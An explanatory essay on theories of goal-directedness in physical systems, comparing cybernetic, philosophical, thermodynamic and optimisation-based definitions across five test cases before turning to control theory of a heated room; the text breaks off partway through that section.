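# Goal-directedness in physical systems: theories from control theory, thermodynamics and formal models of agency

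## What is a goal-directed system?

A goal-directed system is one that tends to reach or keep a certain outcome despite disturbances and different starting points. A thermostat holds a room near 20 °C on both mild and cold days. A bacterium makes its way to a piece of sugar even though small currents keep deflecting it, and a homing torpedo can reach the same ship from the south or the west. Biologists, engineers and philosophers disagree on whether this tendency is enough to make a system goal-directed, or whether the system also needs a particular internal mechanism or a goal of its own.

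Goal-directedness is a topic in teleology, the description or explanation of something by the end it serves or tends towards. Many scientists in fields such as biology still regard explanations by function as indispensable, as Tugby (2024) notes in *Teleology*, although in the usual classroom account Descartes and others removed ends from science in the seventeenth century. The laws of physics, however, relate a system's state at one time to its state at another and contain no term for a goal, so it is not obvious that physicists could study goal-directed systems as such, in the way they study fluids or magnets.

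Much of the unease about goals arises because a cause comes before its effect, whereas a goal lies in the future. The torpedo, for example, turns towards a collision that has not happened. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, write that this seems close to mysticism to a Newtonian scientist, because a state that does not yet exist appears to influence the present.

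The end may also never come about, and Tugby points out that an explanation by ends does not require it to. If decoys draw the torpedo away and it misses, there is no later collision that could have caused it to steer as it did. Only present and past causes move its rudder, namely the sound reaching its sensors now and the circuits that engineers built into it earlier. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) likewise holds that goal-directedness needs neither vital forces nor backward causation. The remaining question is which arrangements of ordinary causes make an outcome so insensitive to where a process starts and what happens on the way.

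### Where convergence occurs

The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on the question, lists at least seven categories of system that converge on an outcome in this way.

| Category | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Embryological | An embryo whose cells move and multiply to make good an injury | The normal body form |
| Physiological | The circulation after a drop in blood pressure | Normal blood pressure |
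| Behavioural | A bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient | A richer patch |
| Evolutionary | A lineage under natural selection | An adaptive peak: a set of traits fitter than its near variants |
| Psychological | A cat stalking a mouse | A caught mouse |
| Technological | A thermostat | The set temperature |
| Physical, non-biological | A hurricane | A stable rotating storm |

Not everyone would accept every row, and the evolutionary one is the most contentious because many biologists who ascribe goals to organisms deny them to evolution. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the usual view that Darwinism rules out a goal for the evolutionary process, even though the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. The claim in the foundation's entry is weaker than the one Darwinism rules out, since a lineage can climb towards a nearby fitness peak without evolution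 as a whole having a goal.

### Five test cases

Theories of goal-directedness differ most visibly in how they classify a handful of simple systems. Five of these are also useful for introducing the concepts the theories use.

The simplest example is a pendulum coming to rest. The angle and speed of the bob describe its condition at any moment. The set of all conditions a system can be in is its state space, which here consists of every possible pair of angle and speed. Because of friction, almost every path through this space winds inwards to a single point, where angle and speed are both zero. That point is an attractor, a state or set of states towards which a system moves from a surrounding region, called its basin. A gust of wind is a disturbance, an influence that pushes the system off the path it would have taken. After the gust, the bob swings for a while and settles again. A marble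 in a bowl also settles again after a push, unless the push sends it over the rim, which is the edge of its basin.

Intuitively, a pendulum has no goal, while a woodpecker hunting for grubs clearly does, a contrast Bedau draws in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Yet the pendulum passes both traditional behavioural tests for goal-directedness: it reaches its end state from many starting points (plasticity), and it returns there after a disturbance (persistence). Bedau cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who feared that if we therefore granted the pendulum a goal, the label would fit "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It counts a ball in a bowl as goal-directed to a very low degree, and a beetle, with its many nested and parallel control systems,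 to a much higher one. This answers Nagel's worry, provided that the degrees themselves distinguish something.

A thermostat, the second case, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heater on when the room is too cold. This is negative feedback, which uses the measured gap between the actual and desired states to reduce that gap. If someone opens a window, the gap grows and the heater runs for longer. Heylighen and Joslyn use this to distinguish a goal from a stable equilibrium. The pendulum returns to rest on its own, while the thermostat must keep intervening to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. However, this contrast depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In winter, the room alone soon leaves 20 °C, but for the room, the thermostat and the heater with its fuel together, 20 °C is roughly an attractor like any other.

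The thermostat's goal can also be expressed as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how well they serve a goal. For a setting of 20 °C, one such function is *u*(*T*) = −(*T* − 20)², which gives 0 at 20 °C, −1 at 19 °C or 21 °C, and −25 at 15 °C. Using this function does not imply that the thermostat has preferences. Most people would call the thermostat's behaviour goal-directed, and the dispute is over whose goal it is. Heylighen and Joslyn hold that its designers built the goal in, whereas an organism has survival as a goal of its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, similarly distinguishes a target that a designer assigns from the goal that a living organisation generates by having to remain viable.

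Intuitions differ sharply over whether the hurricane is goal-directed. Two quantities from thermodynamics, entropy and free energy, help to describe it. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would leave the whole looking the same; in an isolated system it does not fall. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature it is *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is the energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy. (The free energy principle, a theory of brains and organisms, is named after a different, statistical quantity.) A pendulum at rest has no free energy left for swinging. A hurricane needs a continuing supply of free energy from warm ocean water, and as it carries heat up to the colder air above, it raises the total entropy of itself and its surroundings. The rate of that increase is its entropy production.

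Physicists call such structures dissipative. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) gives typhoons as an example and contrasts them with crystals, which sit passively at an energy minimum. A crystal can last without any throughput of energy, but a typhoon decays over land because it loses its energy supply.

McShea and Babcock consider a hurricane goal-directed to some degree. It generates its own parts, such as the eye and the eye wall, which help air to flow and so maintain the storm, and it restores itself after perturbations. Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium. This definition would also seem to include the hurricane, while excluding the ball in the bowl. However, he excludes the ball because we would not intuitively see its return to the bottom as goal-directed, so his definition follows that intuition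 and provides no independent check on it. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of mobile patterns in a computer simulation named Lenia, raises another difficulty. Lenia has no overt energy variable, so its patterns fall outside Heylighen's definition however they behave. The paper instead proposes a single scale, starting with the ball, that ranks systems by the complexity of their attractors.

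Many authors restrict goal-directedness to living things. The biologist Ernst Mayr used the term "teleomatic" for non-living processes that reach an end through natural law alone. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a practical test for biological systems, which is whether an entity placed at random in its normal environment can maintain itself and multiply. A cell often passes this test, but a gene on its own does not. They do not apply the test to storms, but a hurricane could presumably maintain itself and not multiply.

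People disagree less about whether the bacterium is goal-directed. *Escherichia coli* cannot steer directly towards food. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and then swims off in a more or less random direction. It tends to swim for longer before tumbling when the nutrient concentration has been rising, so it drifts up the gradient. This rule for when to tumble is a policy in the technical sense, which means a rule, possibly random, for how a system's outputs depend on its inputs.

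For the policy to work, something inside the cell must vary with the nutrient outside. Mutual information measures this dependence as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is written *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning *Y*. If food is equally likely to be ahead of the cell or behind it, there is one bit of uncertainty about its location. A receptor that is always right would provide the whole bit, while one that is right three times in four would provide only about 0.19 bits.

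McShea and Babcock take the bacterium as a standard example of persistence and plasticity, since it recovers from deflections and can enter the gradient anywhere, but they say it is obviously incapable of literally "knowing" or "trying". Bourrat and Barron are more cautious and leave open whether such a cell represents its environment in any sense. So people agree on the verdict for the bacterium but not on the reason for it.

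The fifth case is a homing torpedo, described by Lee and McShea (2020) in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. The sounds of a passing pod of whales draw it off course, but it turns back towards the target ship when the whales have gone. If the ship moves, the angle of the incoming sound changes and the torpedo turns its rudder in response. A leaf in the wind also travels, but it goes wherever the wind blows, as *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* observes. The Templeton Foundation uses the knee-jerk reflex as a contrast instead, which is automatic and stereotyped, whereas the torpedo adjusts to its target.

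We are also more inclined to describe the torpedo in mental terms than the other machines or the storms. A captain under attack can predict its next turn without knowing how it is built, by supposing that it "wants" to hit the ship and "believes" the ship is where the noise is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He distinguished it from the physical stance, in which one predicts from physical details, and the design stance, in which one predicts from what a thing's parts are for. Bourrat and Barron explain that, on his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict and explain its behavior. Whether the torpedo has a goal apart from anyone's predictions is a further question that intuition does little to settle.

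### Goal, function, purpose and agency

Some of the disagreement over these cases is about words. A goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour tends. A function is what an item does for something else, usually a larger system, and many things have functions but no goals. Tugby notes that a coat peg has a function because people use it, but is too simple to behave in a goal-directed way. Similarly, Okasha points out that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

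When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the goal is a constant level of light. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the benefit is something like avoiding predators. Either way, the behaviour keeps the light level steady but evolved because of some other benefit, and an experimenter who knew only that benefit would look for the wrong goal.

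The word "purpose" often suggests intention. Mayr kept "purposive" for animals that act on a mental representation of their goal, whereas the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, tied purpose to negative feedback. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" in 1958 to avoid the suggestion of intention and to separate the observable goal-directedness of organisms from discredited ideas of a plan in nature. Its users have never agreed on one definition. For Mayr, a teleonomic process is one guided by an evolved program, while Bourrat and Barron use the word for behaviour that proceeds as if it had a goal.

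Agency usually requires more than goal-directedness, since an agent acts, and on many accounts it acts on its own behalf. Bourrat and Barron treat the two as synonyms within biology but admit that they can differ. Some authors apply the term "agency" to largely passive systems, and an evolutionary trend might count as teleological even though no agent is pursuing anything. *A Matter of Time* distinguishes the two notions. On its account, a system that compensates for disturbances and returns to the conditions it needs still lacks a rich form of agency if it isn't organised to anticipate what comes next.

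### Four conditions for a domain of physics

Mayr and Nagel, as Okasha observes, both assumed that apart from a few problem cases they already knew which things were goal-directed, and that these things form a natural kind. He doubts that they were entitled to this. The question whether goal-directed systems could form a domain of physics needs a firmer standard than shared examples, and four conditions seem reasonable:

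1. Physical criteria pick out the members of the domain.
2. The domain has quantities that one can measure.
3. It has regularities that hold across different materials.
4. It makes predictions that could fail.

Superconductivity, for example, meets them. A superconductor loses its electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields, and experimenters can check both without considering what the material is for. Each superconductor has a measurable critical temperature. The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in multiples of the same tiny unit whether the ring is made of lead or niobium. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that a current would cross a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors without any voltage. Experimenters could have refuted this prediction, but they confirmed it within about a year.

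The first condition would require a criterion that classifies the pendulum, the hurricane and the torpedo as goal-directed or not without relying on intuition. The second would require one or more quantities that two laboratories could measure on the same bacterium with the same result. The third would require some relation between such quantities to hold for both cells and circuits. The fourth excludes any account in which a system's goal is simply the state it is later found to end up in.

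## Can purpose be defined by how a system behaves?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) became the starting point for behavioural definitions of purpose. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object, living or not, through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and the relation of that output to its input (the outside events that change the object). They deliberately left out the object's internal structure. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

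### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour very broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. They then divided it into successively narrower classes.

Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if it is not. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which controls energy that remains in the moving air. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. In this account, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Not every machine is purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. They design a clock for a purpose, but its movement tends towards no particular final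 condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can equally well fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

Purposeful behaviour divides further according to whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any visual report to pass from its retina to its muscles in time, so the strike is purposeful but runs without feedback. Where such signals provide negative feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues called the behaviour teleological, which gave an old word a narrow technical meaning. (They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to conflict with the frog. Presumably the frog's view of the fly before the strike is signal enough.)

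Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and nothing suggests that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The senses limit prediction. A bloodhound does not predict as it follows a trail, because scent carries only spatial information.

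Feedback can also fail through overcorrection. A machine chasing a moving light may swing past it by more each time, until it misses altogether. If it corrects by two and a half times its error at each step, an error of 1° becomes −1.5°, then 2.25°, then about −3.4°. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised this pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. This is probably the best argument for their method, since comparing behaviour alone led them to a hypothesis about a mechanism.

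This scheme excludes the pendulum at the first division, because a gust supplies the energy of its swing and its behaviour is therefore passive. But it also excludes a gull soaring back to its nest, whose flight seems purposeful. An observer also needs to know something about what is inside an object to find out where its energy comes from, and the method had set that knowledge aside.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

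The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the rest of the definition covers almost any object. He noted that even a static object exhibits "behaviour" in this sense if things around it move, as when a deer walks past a boulder. The reference to a goal does little to narrow the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "correlation" once without defining it, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. For example, a firework rocket that burns its own fuel and lands on the roof of a shed has reached a definite spatial relation to another object, and only the vague words "may be interpreted" keep us from calling the shed its goal. Taylor suspected that people who identify the goal of a machine are tacitly relying on human purposes.

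Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, held that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, whatever the actor is made of. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that follows a man. The analysis of the car's behaviour is the same whether a human being or mechanical controls drive it. They also distinguished a machine's purpose from its designer's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their remark that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent victims, against its designer's intentions.

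The car example works only because we already know the car is following the man. Until he turns off the road, the car could just as well be heading for the next town. An observer could find out by watching what the car does when he turns, and most later definitions rely on some version of that test. Taylor instead came to explain purpose through an agent's desires and beliefs, which would seem to leave the torpedo with no purpose of its own.

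### The missing goal object

A search can be purposeful even if the thing sought does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, the cat can't reach a correlation with a mouse or be guided by signals from one. The 1943 definition therefore gives the cat no goal, although most people would say it is waiting for a mouse.

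If a system never has to reach its goal, too many goals fit its behavior, as Scheffler pointed out. A cat's crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. We could choose between them by asking what the cat intends, but that would explain one notion of purpose by another, which the behavioral definition was meant to avoid. The same difficulty affects a machine whose swings grow until it misses its target. Tugby asks what distinguishes such a machine from one with no goal if it misses every time.

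Purpose could instead be defined by what the system would do. A cat waiting for a mouse, for example, would chase one if it appeared and adjust its path as the mouse ran. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this proposal either have counterexamples or become empty, and he compares them with attempts to define fragility as a tendency to break when struck. A glass packed in foam is fragile but would not break if struck. Likewise, if a dog would grab the cat the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would not chase the mouse, yet it is still waiting for one. If we add "unless something interferes", interference seems to mean whatever stops the cat from pursuing its goal, which makes the definition circular. Tugby suggests that we might have to accept goal-directedness as a real property of certain complex systems that does not reduce to statements about what they would do.

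A physicist might be less troubled by this, because materials scientists explain the fragility of glass by its structure and surface cracks, and packing it in foam changes neither. If the cat's readiness to chase mice is likewise a condition of its nervous system, the dog does not change that condition. However, this answer gives up the idea that behaviour alone determines whether a system has a purpose.

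### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined a relation between events, which he called directive correlation. It has four terms. *C* is some earlier circumstance that could have had different values, *E* is the resulting state of the environment, *R* is the system's response, and *G* is the outcome. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if two things hold over a range of values of *C*:

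- a change in *C* changes both *E* and *R*;
- each pair of *E* and *R* that arises in this way leads to *G*, while mismatched pairs would not.

For example, an anti-aircraft gun's shells might take 10 seconds to reach a bomber's height. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second covers 1,000 metres in that time, so the gunner has to aim 1,000 metres ahead of it. At 150 metres per second, the gunner has to aim 1,500 metres ahead. The bomber's speed is *C*, the distance it covers is *E*, the lead (how far ahead the gunner aims) is *R*, and a hit is *G*. If the gunner used the 1,000-metre lead against the faster bomber, the shell would burst 500 metres behind it.

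The firework on the shed fails this test, because the rocket would have come down in the same place if the shed had stood ten metres further left. The range of *C* over which the match holds also gives a rough measure of how goal-directed a system is. The definition fits the bacterium less well, because its tumbling is partly random and a cell may swim the wrong way for a while. For such cases we would have to weaken "leads to *G*" to "makes *G* more likely".

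In a pendulum, let *C* be a gust of wind, *E* the displacement of the bob, and *R* the pull that brings it back. The gust changes both *E* and *R*, and the pull always matches the displacement. For a bob of mass *m* at angle *θ*, the restoring pull is *mg* sin *θ*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, so a bob at 10° cannot have the pull of a bob at 5°. The definition assumes that *E* and *R* could have varied separately, which is impossible in a pendulum. Nagel made this assumption an explicit condition, which Bedau traces to Sommerhoff.

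### Nagel's conditions and the equilibrium problem

Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. In his simplified account, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in the direction and by the amount needed to restore the water content. The system therefore shows persistence and plasticity, the two behavioural signs found in both pendulums and woodpeckers. Bedau describes these signs in terms of forces. Deflecting forces push a system away from its end state, and in a persistent system restoring forces eventually balance them.

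Since a damped pendulum and a marble in a bowl also fit this description, a defender of Nagel needs some further condition to exclude them. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. (He counts frictionless pendulums among the troublesome cases, which seems to be a mistake. A push leaves such a pendulum swinging with a new amplitude for ever, so it does not return to anything.)

Nagel worried that if we accept that pendulums have goals, the label will distinguish nothing. Bedau points out that malfunctioning systems would then count as directed to the wrong goal. If a thermostat with a faulty sensor holds a room at 25 °C when the dial is set to 20 °C, its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to 25 °C. Its goal would therefore be 25 °C, and we could no longer say that it was failing.

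Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Bedau objects that Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, and goes through the possible readings.

The condition may require only that at least two independent variables govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band would then meet it if the band changes length with the local temperature, because temperature is independent of gravity. Most real pendulums would too, since things like air resistance also affect them. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum, but not a steel bob swinging above a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes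 the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

The condition could instead require independence between what deflects a system and what restores it. This excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes every regulator that works, since a good heater gives out more heat exactly when the room is losing more. Nagel therefore amended the condition to require that the deflecting and restoring variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two depend on each other only because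 of the linkage.

Bedau replies that the marble also passes this test. If we shatter the bowl, nothing balances the deflecting forces, so the balance was due to the structure of the system. He then considers a reading that rules out simple, direct causal connections between deflection and restoration. He imagines a pendulum hanging from a second pendulum, with a steel bob above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and with a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its workings are very indirect, but it still has no goal. He concludes that pendulums lack value, in the sense of a benefit to something, and that adding complexity would not provide it.

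I think — the point about the bowl is too quick.

An experimenter can disconnect the governor without breaking the engine or the valve, then set the valve to any position at any engine speed. The restoring force on a marble in a bowl can't be set independently of the marble's position in this way. While the bowl is intact, nobody can give a marble two centimetres up the side the restoring force it would have at one centimetre, and breaking the bowl removes that force entirely.

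Nagel's amended condition works better if it requires a link that someone could cut while the parts on either side of it go on working. The governor, the thermostat and the blood then meet the condition. The marble and all of Bedau's pendulums do not, including the elaborate one, where the rubber band responds to traffic and no separate part responds to the position of the bob. A pendulum would meet it if a sensor measured its deflection and adjusted the current in the electromagnet to match, but such a pendulum is a servomechanism, and it no longer seems absurd to class it with the torpedo. Bedau maintains that definitions based on internal structure, such as feedback loops, face analogous problems, and he refers to his general argument against any condition of this type, but the examples discussed here do not establish so general a conclusion.

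### Attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium. This excludes the pendulum, which comes to rest at equilibrium. He argues that the definition implies the features earlier writers used to define goal-directedness, including equifinality (reaching the same end from different starting points) and negative feedback.

With Busseniers and Veloz, in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, he applies the idea to networks of chemical reactions. A very small network is enough to show how it works. Food *f* flows into a tank at a rate *φ*. A substance *a* converts food into more of itself at the rate *kfa*, and breaks down at the rate *δa*:

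d*f*/d*t* = *φ* − *kfa*

d*a*/d*t* = *kfa* − *δa*

The amounts stop changing when *f* = *δ*/*k* and *a* = *φ*/*δ*. With *φ* = 10, *k* = 1 and *δ* = 2, this gives *f* = 2 and *a* = 5. If someone removes most of *a*, food accumulates, the remaining *a* multiplies faster, and the mixture returns to the same amounts. If someone removes all of it, the mixture leaves the basin and *a* never comes back. If the food stops flowing, *a* dies out, so the attractor depends on an outside supply.

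However, nothing in this tank responds to the shortage of *a* as such. The shortage leaves more food for what remains. The same is true of the vortex over a bathtub drain, which Bedau says needs a constant supply of water but has no interests of its own. If the tap is running, the vortex may well form again after someone stirs the water. Heylighen's condition therefore excludes things that relax to equilibrium but not things that relax to a steady flow. The requirement of active intervention, from Heylighen and Joslyn's entry in the Principia Cybernetica Web, helps only if we can say which part of the flow counts as an intervention.

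Attractors also tend to be permanent, but many goals are temporary. For example, a cat stops hunting once it has eaten its mouse. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as transient attractors that last as long as an activity does.

### Guidance by an enclosing field

McShea and Babcock look for the source of persistence outside the system. On their account, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that encloses and guides it. The sound field around the ship guides the torpedo, and the nutrient gradient around the food guides the bacterium. Because the field extends over a wide region, it can guide the entity from many starting points and after a deflection. The entity must also be partly independent of the field, or it could never stray and return.

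This view helps biologists decide what to study. To explain how a bacterium finds sugar, they have to map the gradient as well as the cell. But fields can guide things in very different ways. A magnet's field pulls an iron filing towards it, whereas the sound of a ship exerts almost no force on a torpedo. The torpedo's own motor moves it, and the sound only affects how the rudder turns. McShea and Babcock can treat this as a difference of degree, as they do with the ball in the bowl, but steering something that moves itself seems different in kind from moving an object by force.

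The cat is also a problem for the theory. When it runs to where the mouse is going to be, it heads for a place where the mouse's scent and sound are not yet strongest. When it is in front of an empty hole, there may be no field from a mouse at all. To cover these cases, the theory has to place the guiding field inside the animal, for instance in a state of motivation that encloses and directs its particular movements. We would then need to identify that field independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

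### Flint's optimising systems

A definition from artificial intelligence research explicitly includes the pendulum. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) looks for what a computer program that solves an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people building a house. He describes the whole physical system, builders and bricks together, by three things: a configuration space (his name for the state space), a target set of arrangements that count as success, and a basin larger than the target set. An optimising system tends to reach the target from anywhere in the basin, even when disturbed along the way. For example, if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

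Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly lowers the quantity (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. At each step it subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) from *x*. If someone overwrites *x* while the program is running, the next steps correct the change. The basin has to be worked out even for a program this short, and it is smaller than Flint says. He includes every number the computer can represent, but from −1 the program goes to −1.414, the other root. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so *x* never changes. Above about 22.4 each correction overshoots by more than the last, as with the machine chasing the light, and *x* grows without limit.

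Billiard balls fail the definition because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap fails because it only keeps water where it already was, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A ball rolling into a valley meets the definition. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, but Flint regards this as a difference of degree. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition likewise count any path into an attractor as optimisation, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

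The requirement that the target be small is also difficult to apply, because the target's size depends on how we count states. Flint counts physical configurations, down to the atoms. He therefore denies that the universe as a whole is an optimising system, or allows at most that it is an extremely weak one, because the disordered states towards which it evolves make up almost all the states it could be in. But the same holds for a ball in a sealed valley. As the ball settles, its energy turns into heat, and the atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways with the ball at the bottom and everything slightly warmer than with the ball up on the slope. The target is small only if we count positions of the ball. By Liouville's theorem, any set of exact microscopic states of an isolated classical system keeps the same volume as it evolves, so such a system has no attractors at that level. Attractors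 appear only when we describe the system by a few variables and ignore the rest, and the definition does not specify which variables to use.

Flint also proposes a property, retargetability, that is more useful for the equilibrium problem. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells would make the robot take the ball somewhere else. Without a robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball comes to rest.

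### Regulation and relaxation

A displaced pendulum relaxes because the forces on the bob bring it back. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature through a separate part that responds to deviations and changes what acts on the room. The table shows how each definition classifies the five test cases. Most of these authors classified only some of the cases themselves, so the other entries are based on the wording of their definitions.

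| Definition | Pendulum | Thermostat | Hurricane | Bacterium | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: active, with negative feedback | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Sommerhoff: directive correlation | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if chance is allowed for | Yes |
| Nagel: persistence and plasticity only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nagel: with a link that can be cut | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
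| Heylighen: attractor far from equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McShea and Babcock: guidance by a field | Very low degree | Low degree | Some degree | Yes | Yes |
| Flint: optimising system | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes, while its energy supply lasts | Yes | Yes |

Every definition counts the thermostat, the bacterium and the torpedo as goal-directed, so the choice between definitions depends on how they classify the pendulum and the hurricane. If regulation requires a separable link, the hurricane counts as relaxation rather than regulation. Low pressure at its centre draws air inwards by the ordinary laws of fluid motion, and no one could disconnect the inflow from the pressure and leave both working.

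Negative feedback, directive correlation and Nagel's amended condition all distinguish regulation from relaxation, but they require looking inside the system. For example, two closed rooms might both stay near 20 °C, one because it has a thermostat with a heater and a cooler, and the other because its walls are full of a wax that melts at 20 °C, absorbing heat as it melts and releasing it as it sets. The first room is regulated and the second merely relaxes, but until the wax has all melted or all set, their temperatures may be too similar to tell which is which.

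An experimenter can still tell the thermostat from the wax by interfering with their parts. A warm hand around the thermostat's sensor makes the cooler run even though the room is not hot, while the wax has no sensor to interfere with. A decoy misdirects a torpedo in the same way. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it cannot use as food, so the bacterium also responds to a signal that can be present without the benefit. This kind of test even helps with the cat at the empty hole, because an experimenter can find out which sights and sounds make it pounce.

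The test may include processes that few people would say have a goal. Over hundreds of thousands of years, for example, a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again. One could in principle add or remove carbon dioxide at any temperature, so the link between the two is separable. The test also does not help with the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 25 °C. It identifies the temperature that the device regulates, but gives no basis for calling that temperature wrong.

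## What does control theory explain about goal-seeking?

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to keep a system in a desired state by adjusting its inputs. Engineers use it to calculate how closely a thermostat can hold a room to its set temperature, how fast the room recovers from a draught, and how much the thermostat has to measure. It also distinguishes regulation from relaxation more precisely.

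### A heated room

Let *T* be the temperature of a room and *T*ₒᵤₜ the temperature outside. The heat capacity *C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, *k* is the rate at which heat leaks out per degree of difference, and *u* is the heater's output. Then

*C* d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ) + *u*

A proportional controller makes the heater's output proportional to the gap between the set point *T*∗ and the actual temperature:

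*u* = *K*(*T*∗ − *T*)

The number *K* is the gain. Take *k* = 1, *K* = 9 and *T*∗ = 20, with heat in units of 100 watts. The temperature stops changing when the heater replaces exactly what leaks out, which happens at

*T* = (*kT*ₒᵤₜ + *KT*∗) / (*k* + *K*)

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 180/10 = 18 °C. At −10 °C outside, it settles at 17 °C. The ten-degree drop outside therefore cools the room by only one degree, whereas without the heater the room would cool by all ten. But the room never reaches 20 °C, because a proportional heater gives out heat only while there is an error. Holding the room at 18 °C takes 18 units of heat, or 1.8 kilowatts, and the heater produces that much only when the room is two degrees too cold. A gain of 99 would still leave the room at 19.8 °C. In a real room, where the sensor lags behind the air, a very high gain can also cause overcorrection that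 grows with each swing.

Integral action removes the remaining error. The engineer adds a term *w* that accumulates the error over time:

*u* = *K*(*T*∗ − *T*) + *w*, with d*w*/d*t* = *J*(*T*∗ − *T*)

While the room is below 20 °C, *w* keeps growing, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. So if the room's temperature settles, it settles at exactly 20 °C, whatever the values of *k* and *K*. The term *w* ends up at 20 units when it is 0 °C outside and at 30 units when it is −10 °C, so its value comes to match the weather, a simple case of what control theorists call the internal model principle. This works only for constant disturbances. If the temperature outside falls by one degree every hour and *J* = 2, the room stays half a degree too cold.

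### The same equation without a controller

Putting the proportional rule into the room's equation gives

*C* d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ) − *K*(*T* − *T*∗)

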